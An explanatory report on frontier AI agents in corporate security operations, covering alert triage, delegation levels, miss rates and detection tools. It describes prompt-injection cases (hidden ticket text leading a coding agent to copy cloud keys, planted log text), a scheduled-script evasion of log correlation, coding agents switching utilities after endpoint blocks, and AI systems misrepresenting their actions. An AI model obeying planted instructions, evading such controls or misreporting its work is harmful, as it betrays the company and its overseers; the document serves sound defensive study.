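# Trust and Failure in Frontier AI Used for Corporate Security Work

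## What is an AI system trusted to do in corporate security?

Companies have begun to give parts of their computer security work to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large bodies of text and can read, write, produce code and operate other software. They read security alerts, gather evidence about possible intrusions and, at some companies, take defensive steps such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. Much of this happens in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. In *The Augmented Analyst*, Hubbard divides the work of any SOC into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats.

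### One alert, from log entry to response

Laptops, servers, firewalls and login services write far more logs than anyone could read. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects them in one place, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something does not fit. It can only analyse the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for security teams, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), gives the example of a company that forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, leaving a blind spot on the other two.

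Other systems also raise alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches processes, files and connections on individual computers. Identity management holds the accounts, controls what each can open and records who logged in from where. Data-loss prevention looks for confidential material leaving the company, for instance by email or upload. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the practitioners surveyed said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

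*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a real alert from November 2025 at a university SOC where researchers took jobs as entry-level analysts. A machine on the network had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection, and the traffic matched the signature of a backdoor named SteamCleanup. Normally, a tier 1 analyst claims such a ticket, looks up the addresses and writes down the findings. The analyst then makes the first decision about the alert, known as alert triage, which is whether to close it as harmless or pass it to tier 2, whose analysts know the network better and can see more of it.

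In this case the researchers gave the ticket to an agent, a model connected to tools and data that can take several steps towards a goal by itself. The agent found the connection in one SIEM. It then looked up the suspect domain in VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many malware scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the numerical address. The agent got the machine's internal address from a second SIEM, identified the device from the network's address log, and found the owner's name in the identity system. In its report, it described the domain as a confirmed command server for the backdoor and the machine as probably compromised. It recommended isolating the machine and blocking the domain.

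Banstola and colleagues count this as a success, but "confirmed" is a strong word for a domain that 78 of 95 scanners had not flagged, in an alert whose signature name included a question mark. The verdict may well be right, since scanners often lag behind new malware, but it is still a judgement, and somebody has to decide whether to act on it. If they do, the EDR software isolates the laptop, the firewall blocks the domain, and an administrator resets the owner's password. Many SOCs run such steps through a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which executes playbooks that staff wrote in advance.

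### Where frontier models come in

The most basic use is as a reference tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 45 analysts in one organisation, who put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about drafting or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which cites the same study, adds that the analysts made the decisions themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer systems do much more.

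The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* lists security tasks that models can do. They can triage alerts from across a company's systems and combine logs and forensic traces into a single account of an incident. They can review log samples for things an attacker could do without setting off an alert, which helps staff write better detection rules. They can also find accounts with more access than their owners need, and sequence containment steps across machines and accounts. Suppliers also advertise agents for threat hunting, the search for intruders whom no alert has flagged, but products can lag behind announcements. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, itself a vendor's page, describes a supplier that announced nine kinds of agent in April 2025 but provided only one, for triage and investigation, in its August 2026 trial.

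Unlike a SOAR playbook, which repeats the same steps each time, an agent bases its next query on what the last one returned. This lets it pursue cases that nobody foresaw, but it may also take different steps if given the same case again.

The agent saves time, but the saving is easy to overstate. Banstola and colleagues worked eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and report that the agent cut the time by roughly 40%. Their own timings add up to about 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a cut of a little over a third. The saving depended heavily on which method came first. The agent more than halved the time on the four tickets that the researchers first worked by hand, but saved about 4% on the four they first worked with the agent. A person who has already seen the evidence is quicker the second time, and eight tickets are too few to show where between those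 two figures the true saving lies.

### What an agent consists of

*Elements of agentic systems*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, lists four components of a single agent: the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. It also includes the design of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring. For security work, credentials and the policy layer need to be named separately within that design.

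The model produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a query, command or other function outside the model. The instructions are standing text that describes the job; Banstola and colleagues wrote their SOC's working practices into theirs. Memory carries notes from one step or case to the next. Credentials are the accounts and keys the agent uses to log in to everything else, and they determine the most damage it can do, regardless of its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, likewise ties an agent's level of risk directly to its privileges. The old rule of least privilege therefore gives a user or program only the access its task requires.

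The policy layer is ordinary code outside the model that determines which of the model's proposed decisions and actions take effect. It might allow a request to isolate an employee's laptop but block the same request for the server that handles everyone's logins. An attacker can change a model's behaviour by planting text in the evidence (prompt injection), for example in a log file, but this does not work on the policy layer because it is not a language model. The university's agent needed such a layer less because every tool its builders describe only looked up information, so it could recommend isolation but not carry it out.

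A trace is the ordered record of what an agent was asked, what it read, which tools it called and what they returned. For the backdoor alert, the trace holds the ticket, five lookups with their results, and the final report. A reviewer can check each of those, but a missing lookup is much harder to spot. None of the five lookups established which program on the laptop had opened the connection, although EDR software records this.

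### Four levels of delegation

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) grades SOC autonomy from 0, where analysts do everything by hand, to 4, where AI agents run the work with minimal oversight. The table applies the four levels above 0 to the backdoor alert.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reports that the laptop is probably infected and recommends isolation | Checks the evidence, decides and isolates the machine |
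| Act after approval | Prepares the isolation command and waits | Approves or refuses |
| Act within fixed limits | Isolates ordinary laptops at once and refers servers to staff | Sets the limits and handles the exceptions |
| Act alone | Isolates any machine, resets the account and closes the ticket | Looks at results afterwards, if at all |

Labels for these levels vary enough to mislead a buyer. The framework uses "human-in-the-loop" for its third level, where analysts step in only in exceptional cases. Many readers would take the phrase to mean that a person approves each action.

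Closing an alert is an action, just as isolating a server is, even though it looks like paperwork, because usually nobody looks at the alert again. A triage agent that can close tickets without review is acting alone on the decision that matters most when the attack is real, even if it has no power over any machine. The level therefore applies to each kind of decision separately, and one agent may hold several levels at once.

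### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is someone's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. A team may trust a poor system's verdicts because they read well, or distrust a good system and recheck every line. Crowley considers the first case, in which an analyst trusts a tool, the biggest AI risk in the SOC. Practitioners seem to agree. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026) interviewed 25 of them, who blamed the limits of LLMs in their work less on the models than on their SOCs' lack of readiness and the human tendency to over-rely on AI.

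*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), which covers power, water and other critical infrastructure, defines operational trustworthiness as a property of a whole workflow, of which a model's average accuracy is only one part. The workflow must stay bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions, including manipulation by an adversary, missing data and time pressure.

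The question "can we trust this model?" can therefore be answered only for a specific task, set of permissions and version. The task matters because skill at explaining a command is poor evidence of skill at spotting an intruder. Permissions matter because a wrong verdict can cause an outage if the system is able to isolate servers, whereas a read-only system would only produce incorrect text. The version matters because a test result applies only to the system as it was tested. In the university SOC, the model ran on local hardware, so its weights changed only when the staff changed them, but any analyst could rewrite the agent's instructions from the chat screen. An agent with new instructions may behave differently on alerts that it handled well last month.

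### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a real attack that the system classifies as harmless, and a false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that it classifies as an attack. Both errors predate LLMs. A SIEM whose rules are not sensitive enough raises no alert during an attack, while one whose rules are too sensitive produces more alerts than analysts can handle. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that teams overloaded in this way miss real incidents or respond late. AI triage adds a second place for each error to occur. For example, the SIEM may raise a correct alert that the model then classifies as harmless.

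Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a system catches attacks, because most alerts are false. If 5 in 1,000 alerts are real, a system that closes every alert is right 99.5% of the time but misses every attack.

A missed attack also usually costs far more than a needless investigation. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being a real attack, a miss costs *M*, and a needless investigation costs *F*. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and passing it on has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, so closing is cheaper only when *p* is below *F* / (*F* + *M*). For example, if a needless investigation uses $50 of an analyst's time and an unnoticed intrusion costs $500,000, the system should close the alert only if the chance of an attack is below about 1 in 10,000.

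Isolating a server requires a higher probability of attack than investigating an alert, because a false alarm then costs more than an analyst's time. If wrongly shutting down a payment server costs $200,000, and isolating it in time would prevent the whole $500,000 loss, then isolation pays only when *p* is above 200,000 / 700,000, or about 29%. An alert with a 5% chance of being real should therefore go to a person, because it is much too dangerous to close but far too unlikely to be an attack to justify taking the server down. These decisions assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About one in twenty of the alerts to which it assigns 5% should turn out to be an attack.

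### How far companies have gone

Figures for AI use in security in 2026 range from 79% of teams to under 5%, mostly because they count different things. The 79% comes from Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners for SANS, a training institute that takes vendor sponsorship, and it covers any use of AI or machine learning. Only 36% had made these tools part of a defined workflow, while in the other 43% analysts used them without one. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a similar 77% of organisations, but the leading uses were phishing detection, anomaly detection and user behaviour analysis, which older statistical software has done for years. Because both figures can include such software, neither is good evidence about frontier models.

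Adoption figures are lower when the questions are narrower, and most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence firm, found that 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) reports that almost half were using or piloting agents for threat intelligence. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey of 250 people, reports that 40% had deployed AI in the SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The lowest figure is an estimate by the analyst firm Gartner, cited by Vectra AI, that SOC agents proper have reached between 1% and 5% of their market.

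Satisfaction with AI lags behind its adoption. The Hacker News (2026) reported a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which about 10% had received excellent value from AI, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* describes a separate SANS survey in which trust in AI decisions was the leading barrier to integration, cited by 40%. A year earlier, the leading barrier had been the technical work of integration.

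The Prophet Security survey has the best available numbers on how much authority companies delegate to AI, though the vendor has an interest in the results. About 100 of the 250 respondents (40%) run AI in the SOC. Of these teams, 13% limit it to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions that a person then carries out, 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, and 13% (about thirteen teams) let it execute medium-risk actions as well. 57% have a person review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 5% have no formal check.

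## Why do ordinary security tools miss AI failures?

The security tools a company already runs look for traces of an intruder, such as a malicious file, a stolen password or a strange sequence of commands. An AI agent that fails while handling the company's alerts often leaves none of these, because the company itself installed the agent and issued its account, and because sometimes the failure is something the agent did not do.

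### What each tool looks for

Malware scanners compare files with signatures, which are patterns from known malicious programs. This works when an attacker brings a harmful file, but many no longer do. The security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to The Hacker News. An AI agent needs no harmful file either, because it works through programs already on the machine. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that commercial agents also run inside programs with a valid digital signature from the vendor, which shows who made the program but not what it is doing. If a misled agent copies a customer list with the operating system's copy command, the scanner has no malicious file to match.

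EDR behaviour rules assume that some actions, such as decrypting the passwords saved in a browser, are rare outside attacks. Coding agents weaken that assumption because their ordinary work includes many actions that used to be typical of intruders. EDR records also leave out why an agent acted. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent writes a file, the software logs the write but not the request that led to it. The same few events could mean that the agent saved a setting or stole a password.

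A SIEM needs something to link events from different logs, usually a shared account, a shared machine or a short interval between them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) shows how an agent can break that link. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. After the agent's session ends, the computer's own scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker's server. The logs may contain both halves of the attack, but the scheduler's process is not a descendant of the agent's, and the two halves may be hours apart.

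Identity checks assume that whoever holds an account intends what it does. A misled agent can pass these checks because it uses a valid account to take a permitted action on someone else's behalf. Asking employees whether they recognize the activity is also less informative than it used to be. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), a review of alerts by the security company Intezer, notes that activity the user knew nothing about once usually meant that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now the user's own agent may be responsible.

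Data-loss prevention works best when confidential material keeps a recognisable form and passes through a channel the company monitors. An AI agent can paraphrase a confidential contract so that the text no longer matches the original. It also sends company data to the model's supplier in its prompts, over a connection the company may have approved. Li and colleagues found that simple pattern checks work well for fixed strings such as passwords and access keys, but fail when the danger depends on what a tool does or on the context of a request.

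### Missing events and authorised events

Some failures produce no event. When a triage agent wrongly judges an attack harmless, it closes the ticket, and the closure looks the same as a correct one. The university's agent, for instance, never looked up which program had opened the suspicious connection. Logs don't record a lookup that never happened, so no rule can match it. The intruder may set off more alerts, which gives the company another chance to catch the attack, but the same agent may triage those too.

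In other cases the event appears in the log but passes every check. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agentic AI gives a hypothetical example in which a company sets up an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

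This is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The audit log shows a trusted agent performing a permitted task, so the fraud looks legitimate and takes longer to detect. To catch it, somebody would have to check whether anyone ordered the goods being paid for and who asked for the contract to change, but security logs rarely contain either fact. A SOC agent that isolated a healthy server because of text planted in a log file would leave a similar record, showing the right account running a permitted command.

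### Harmless agents that look like intruders

A failure can also be visible and still go unnoticed, because harmless agents produce so many similar events. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days in June 2026 on Windows computers running the company's endpoint software. Sophos counted the machines on which its rules had blocked activity started by an AI coding agent. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the total, and rules against running suspicious code accounted for 28.8%.

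The credential rule that fires most often detects programs decrypting saved browser data. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, does this to automate a browser session. In another case, endpoint software blocked OpenAI's Codex when it tried to download a Python installer from the genuine Python website using certutil, a Windows utility that intruders often misuse for downloads. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second utility, bitsadmin, which a different rule blocked. Changing method after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but Sophos now finds harmless agents doing it routinely.

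These percentages are shares of the blocked activity, so they do not show how often agents trip a rule. Calculating that would require the number of machines that ran agents without incident, which Sophos does not give. Sophos describes the shift as not large yet. It also could not establish that every case was harmless. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

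The obvious remedy is to exempt known agents from the noisiest rules. The Hacker News suggests exempting them from rules about running code, based on the agent, working folder or download source, while keeping the rules about credentials in force. That division seems right, but any exemption can hide an attack, because an agent under an attacker's influence has the same name and parent process as one doing its job.

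### The same two steps in three sessions

Suppose a coding agent can open a file that holds the keys to the company's cloud storage. In one session, a developer asks it to upload a new version of a program, so the agent reads the keys and connects to the storage service. In another session, the developer asks it to fix a test that fails because the test can't reach the storage. The agent reads the keys and uploads test data to the live system, which nobody wanted. In a third session, the developer asks for a summary of a support ticket. An outsider has hidden instructions in the ticket for the agent to copy the key file into storage the outsider rents from the same service.

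| Record | As asked | By mistake | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR, files | Agent opens the key file | Same | Same |
| EDR, network | Agent connects to the storage service | Same | Same |
| Account on the laptop | Developer | Same | Same |
| Company's log at the storage service | Valid login and upload | Same | Nothing |
| Destination in the tool call | Company's storage | Same | Outsider's storage |
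| Developer's prompt | Upload the new version | Fix the failing test | Summarise the ticket |
| What the agent read beforehand | Upload instructions | Test's error message | Ticket with hidden text |

The endpoint and account records are identical in all three sessions. The theft sends data to a different destination, and a data-loss system that decrypts outgoing traffic might also recognise the keys. The mistake is harder to find because only the prompt and the preceding text distinguish it from the upload the developer wanted. Even with that text, a person has to decide whether "fix the failing test" allowed the agent to use live keys.

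Security records may fit two explanations equally well. In July 2026 Elastic, a security software company, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code was running with flags that reduce its requests for approval. Commands run under the agent logged in to a web address belonging to a free tunnelling service, with the password in the command itself, and fetched spending figures. They then opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep it open. Some status messages were in Cyrillic. No single detection rule covered the whole sequence.

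Elastic concluded that the activity could be a developer managing a private dashboard from elsewhere or something more serious, and advised analysts to write down both explanations when the evidence supports both. A record of what the developer had asked for might well have shown which was correct.

### Rare, or hard to see?

Fishbein's review of about 16.9 million alerts, published in August 2026, found no compromised agents. Some 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Fishbein classed 94.1% of those as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as an agent that wrote every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file to read one of them. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. The confirmed ones were mostly phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent.

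This sample is large enough to limit how common such compromises can be. When a search of *n* independent cases finds none, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is about 1 in 24,000 for 73,000 alerts. However, this assumes that the reviewer would recognise every compromised agent. If inspection catches only one in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 2,400. The alerts are also not independent, since many come from the same customers and the same few rules, so the real limit is higher still.

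Inspection may not catch them all. Fishbein's examples rely largely on process trees, file paths and command lines, the same records that were identical in the three sessions above. Where purpose matters, Fishbein has to infer it. In one case, Cursor copied secrets out of a computer's memory with a known password-stealing technique, and Fishbein writes that it was "likely" trying to finish a debugging task. That may be true, but a misled agent could leave the same process tree. Intezer's platform had also closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without an analyst seeing them, and Intezer, which sells automated triage, has an interest in most alerts being safe to close.

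Sophos' casework has the same gap. *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that analysts had tagged as involving AI. Harmless developer tools accounted for 25 of them. In two others, a malicious software package had run on a customer's machine, and Sophos could not tell whether a person or an agent had installed it.

Companies have probably not suffered a wave of noisy compromises through their own AI agents, since these would have set off alerts that an investigator could trace. The Intezer review starts from alerts, so it cannot count compromises that set off none. It also doesn't measure wrong verdicts by an AI analyst, which raise no alert of their own.

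### Linking actions to their causes

Better records would have to connect what an agent did with why it did it. According to *AgentSight* (2025), monitoring tools record one or the other. Application tracing records prompts and tool calls but misses whatever happens outside the agent's own process. System tracing records commands and connections, but these don't show whether the task was harmless or malicious.

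Bao and colleagues use labels to link an agent's exchanges with its model to the activity that follows on the computer. Their software, AgentLoupe, runs on that computer and reads each exchange before outgoing messages are encrypted and after incoming ones are decrypted. It gives each exchange a number, which the operating system's core passes to every process the agent starts and every file it writes. Any program that later opens one of those files gets the number too. In the scheduled-script attack, AgentLoupe traced the eventual connection back to the request that had produced the script. It also linked two separate sessions, one that planted an instruction in a file and another that later obeyed it. The software slowed the agent's work by at most 8%. However, both cases were staged, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread.

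Records of which program changed which file can identify the agent responsible, but not why it made the change. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested such records on 21 attacks and 21 matching harmless runs. They identified the agent correctly in all 42 runs, so they did not distinguish the attacks from the legitimate work.

When an agent acts on another organisation's systems, the evidence is also split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. OpenAI had the detailed logs and had noticed odd activity on its side, but the attack was attributed to its agents only when the two companies' investigations came together.

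The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a human-readable log of which tools a SOC's own triage agent used and what information it retrieved. It also recommends giving each agent a separate identity, so that its actions do not appear under an employee's name. The SOC can detect a skipped search from this log only if it has decided beforehand which searches each type of alert requires. Ordinary code can then compare that list with the log.

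### ADR at Uber

ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) is the fullest published attempt to collect such records across a large company. Li and colleagues, most of them at Uber, ran it there for more than ten months, covering over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A small program on each laptop reads the session files saved by Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reconstructs the user's prompts, the model's stated reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It also lists the tools and software packages available to the agent. The program runs once an hour, so it finds problems after they have happened.

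Two models then examine the sessions. A fast one closes the clearly harmless ones and passes the rest to a slower one, which investigates them and can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy. Before deployment, a separate group of agents invents variations on known attacks and tries them in an isolated environment. Variations that do damage while looking harmless go into the slower model's reference material.

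Li and colleagues built a test of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, with an average of 28.5 tool calls per task. ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms. Three other detectors caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms each, although the team had designed the test and adapted those detectors to it. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 attacks with three false alarms. ADR used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best models, so a version using newer models might do better.

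The results varied greatly by type of attack. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Those five are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are the closest to the procurement example, in which every action is authorised. Some of the misses occurred because the fast model discarded real attacks in its first check. When the team removed it and sent everything to the slower model, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to about 80%, at 29% higher cost and with two false alarms.

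ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day across Uber's 10,000 daily sessions. In production, Uber's analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts to be false and 34% to be real problems. The other 17% correctly detected activity that turned out to be harmless, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The analysts labeled only sessions that ADR flagged, so their labels can't show what share of attacks it missed.

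Uber's records are better than Intezer's for judging how rare hijacked agents are, because they include the prompts. The most common real problem was exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of cases in which passwords or keys had left the company's network by accident. Li and colleagues describe other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare in production. At this one company, then, the kinds of agent hijacking that ADR can detect seem to be rare, while careless handling of secrets was common and had gone largely unnoticed.

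ADR often reported an exposure after the credential had already left. Uber therefore added a check that scans each prompt for passwords and keys before the agent receives it, and can block the prompt. Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were real. It uses fixed patterns and no language model, which works because keys have a recognisable form.

### Agents the company never approved

None of this helps with an agent the company does not know about, because nobody is collecting its trace. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. All but one reported unsanctioned use of AI, mostly staff using public chatbots. The interviews found no evidence of agents, but most interviewees were senior staff, who may not know what runs on an engineer's laptop.

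Network monitoring can show a connection to an AI supplier but not which program made it, and it misses models that run on the laptop itself. A software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an agent that is just a script of a few dozen lines. A rule based only on behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from what Canale and Soulis call its behavioural twin, which is the same program running the same commands but connected to an ordinary web service instead of a model. The rule therefore either misses the agent or flags the harmless program.

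Their own detector, which they tested in November 2026, therefore checks what is at the other end of the connection. It scans a Windows computer once an hour for programs connected to known AI services. It identifies these connections using the computer's short-term record of web names it has looked up and the address ranges that some suppliers publish. It then checks whether the same program runs commands, and adds evidence from installed software and settings.

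Canale and Soulis ran 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, including three twins, five times each on one laptop. One simple behaviour rule caught 9 of the agents and another caught 10, but each also flagged 4 harmless programs, including all three twins. The new detector flagged no harmless programs and caught every agent in at least three of the five runs.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this overstates how well the detector would work in a company. They had corrected it after seeing some of the same tests, and they ran each scan seconds after the agent started. For suppliers without their own published addresses, the record of web names expires within one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. An agent that connected only occasionally showed up in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. The detector also missed an agent that ran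 for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. So although a detection is good evidence of an agent, a clean scan does little to rule one out.

Unapproved AI use can also occur inside the SOC. Many teams in Crowley's survey had no defined workflow for AI, and if an analyst took a verdict from a private chatbot, the company would have no record of it to review.

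### Privacy, tampering and stated reasoning

The prompt was the record that distinguished a mistake from a legitimate request, but it is also among the most private records. Uber removes passwords from stored sessions where it can, encrypts the data and restricts access to security staff, but it keeps the sessions for 13 months. Canale and Soulis's detector, by contrast, never reads prompts or file contents. It notifies users when it finds an unapproved agent, but without those records it cannot determine what the agent was doing.

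Over time, even this limited record shows when each person works with an agent. European data protection law requires employers to tell staff about such collection, and Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume they need a formal impact assessment. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor employees.

Logs are useful only if the agent and its attackers cannot change them. ADR reads session files stored on the user's own laptop, so anything running with that user's rights could in principle edit them before the hourly collection. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad access and does both. The Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, that a person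 approve any request to delete them, and that independent monitoring systems check the agent's reports against system records. A missing record can also be a warning. Canale and Soulis's detector writes a summary after every scan, so a computer that sends none for more than a day needs attention.

The model's stated reasoning is the least reliable part of the record. The model generates it as it does its final answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the decision. Planted text that misleads the agent can also shape its explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions, and recommends checks that flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. Li and colleagues feed the reasoning to their detector but do not test whether the reasoning is truthful. It can still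 give an investigator leads, but the prompts, tool calls and results are better evidence. If the agent states in its reasoning that it checked the login records but the trace contains no such query, the reviewer should assume that the check never happened.

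## How often does an AI analyst dismiss a real attack?

Published miss rates for AI triage range from almost zero to 70%. Much of that variation comes from how the model receives the evidence and how the designers organise its work, so a single rate is of little use without a description of the test that produced it.

### 1,247 alerts and a live SIEM

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH from public recordings of a company network under staged attack. They replayed four days of logs in order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised. The attack had caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 were harmless. An AI system received one alert at a time and chose what to search for, such as other alerts on the same machine or everything involving one user name. It then escalated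 or dismissed the alert.

Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that is well behind the best models now. They ran it in five common ways and in a sixth of their own design, called AIDA. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | How the model works | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
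| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separates investigation, challenge and decision | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

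Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five common methods, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attacks.

These results cover one model and one attack campaign, and 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker looks for a way in. Guessing folder names on a web server caused 126 of these alerts, scanning for weaknesses in the website software WordPress caused 94, and searching for open network services caused three. The other two came from a later stage, when the attacker tried to gain administrator rights. The miss rates therefore mostly measure how often the model dismissed noisy scans, and they are weak evidence of how it would treat an alert about a stolen password.

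### Where the investigations went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues could look for patterns in all 6,235 investigations because the test recorded every search and result. The clearest pattern was that the AI dismissed attacks more often when its searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

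An empty result shows only that nothing matched that query in that period. The agent may have searched too short a period, or looked for repeats of something the attacker did once. Attacks that leave few records may also be harder to judge, so the empty searches may not have caused all of these errors. But on the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why it missed more attacks.

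The habit of dismissing an alert when an investigation finds no records is easy to overlook because it is usually right. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 dismissals of attacks. The habit would look even safer in a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer.

Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, the model changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly added false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records and reached a different verdict from the same evidence and its own earlier argument.

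All five methods also made roughly as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them had found fewer records when they dismissed. A careful analyst would search more before dismissing, because one suspicious record can justify an escalation, but ruling out an attack means looking in several places.

Most of the missed attacks were detectable with the tools provided. Between them, the five methods caught 199 of the 225, although the best single method caught 134. Only three attack alerts had a log line identical to a harmless one.

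### AIDA, step by step

AIDA gives three jobs to separate calls to the model and a fourth to ordinary code:

1. The Strategist, a model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs them. It records in a ledger whether each search returned records, came back empty or failed. The software only adds to this ledger and never overwrites it.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
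4. The Adversary, a model with a fresh context, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the proposal, or for something missing that could change it.
5. The Judge, also a model, reads both sides and either decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three. To dismiss an alert it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

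One alert concerned a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, that it was an attack. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, which would fit a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 attacks, compared with 91 for Direct-Prompt. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while Direct-Prompt sent about 10.8%. Of the 95 additional escalations, 84 were real attacks and 11 were false alarms. AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert. The cheapest of the five common methods cost under two cents.

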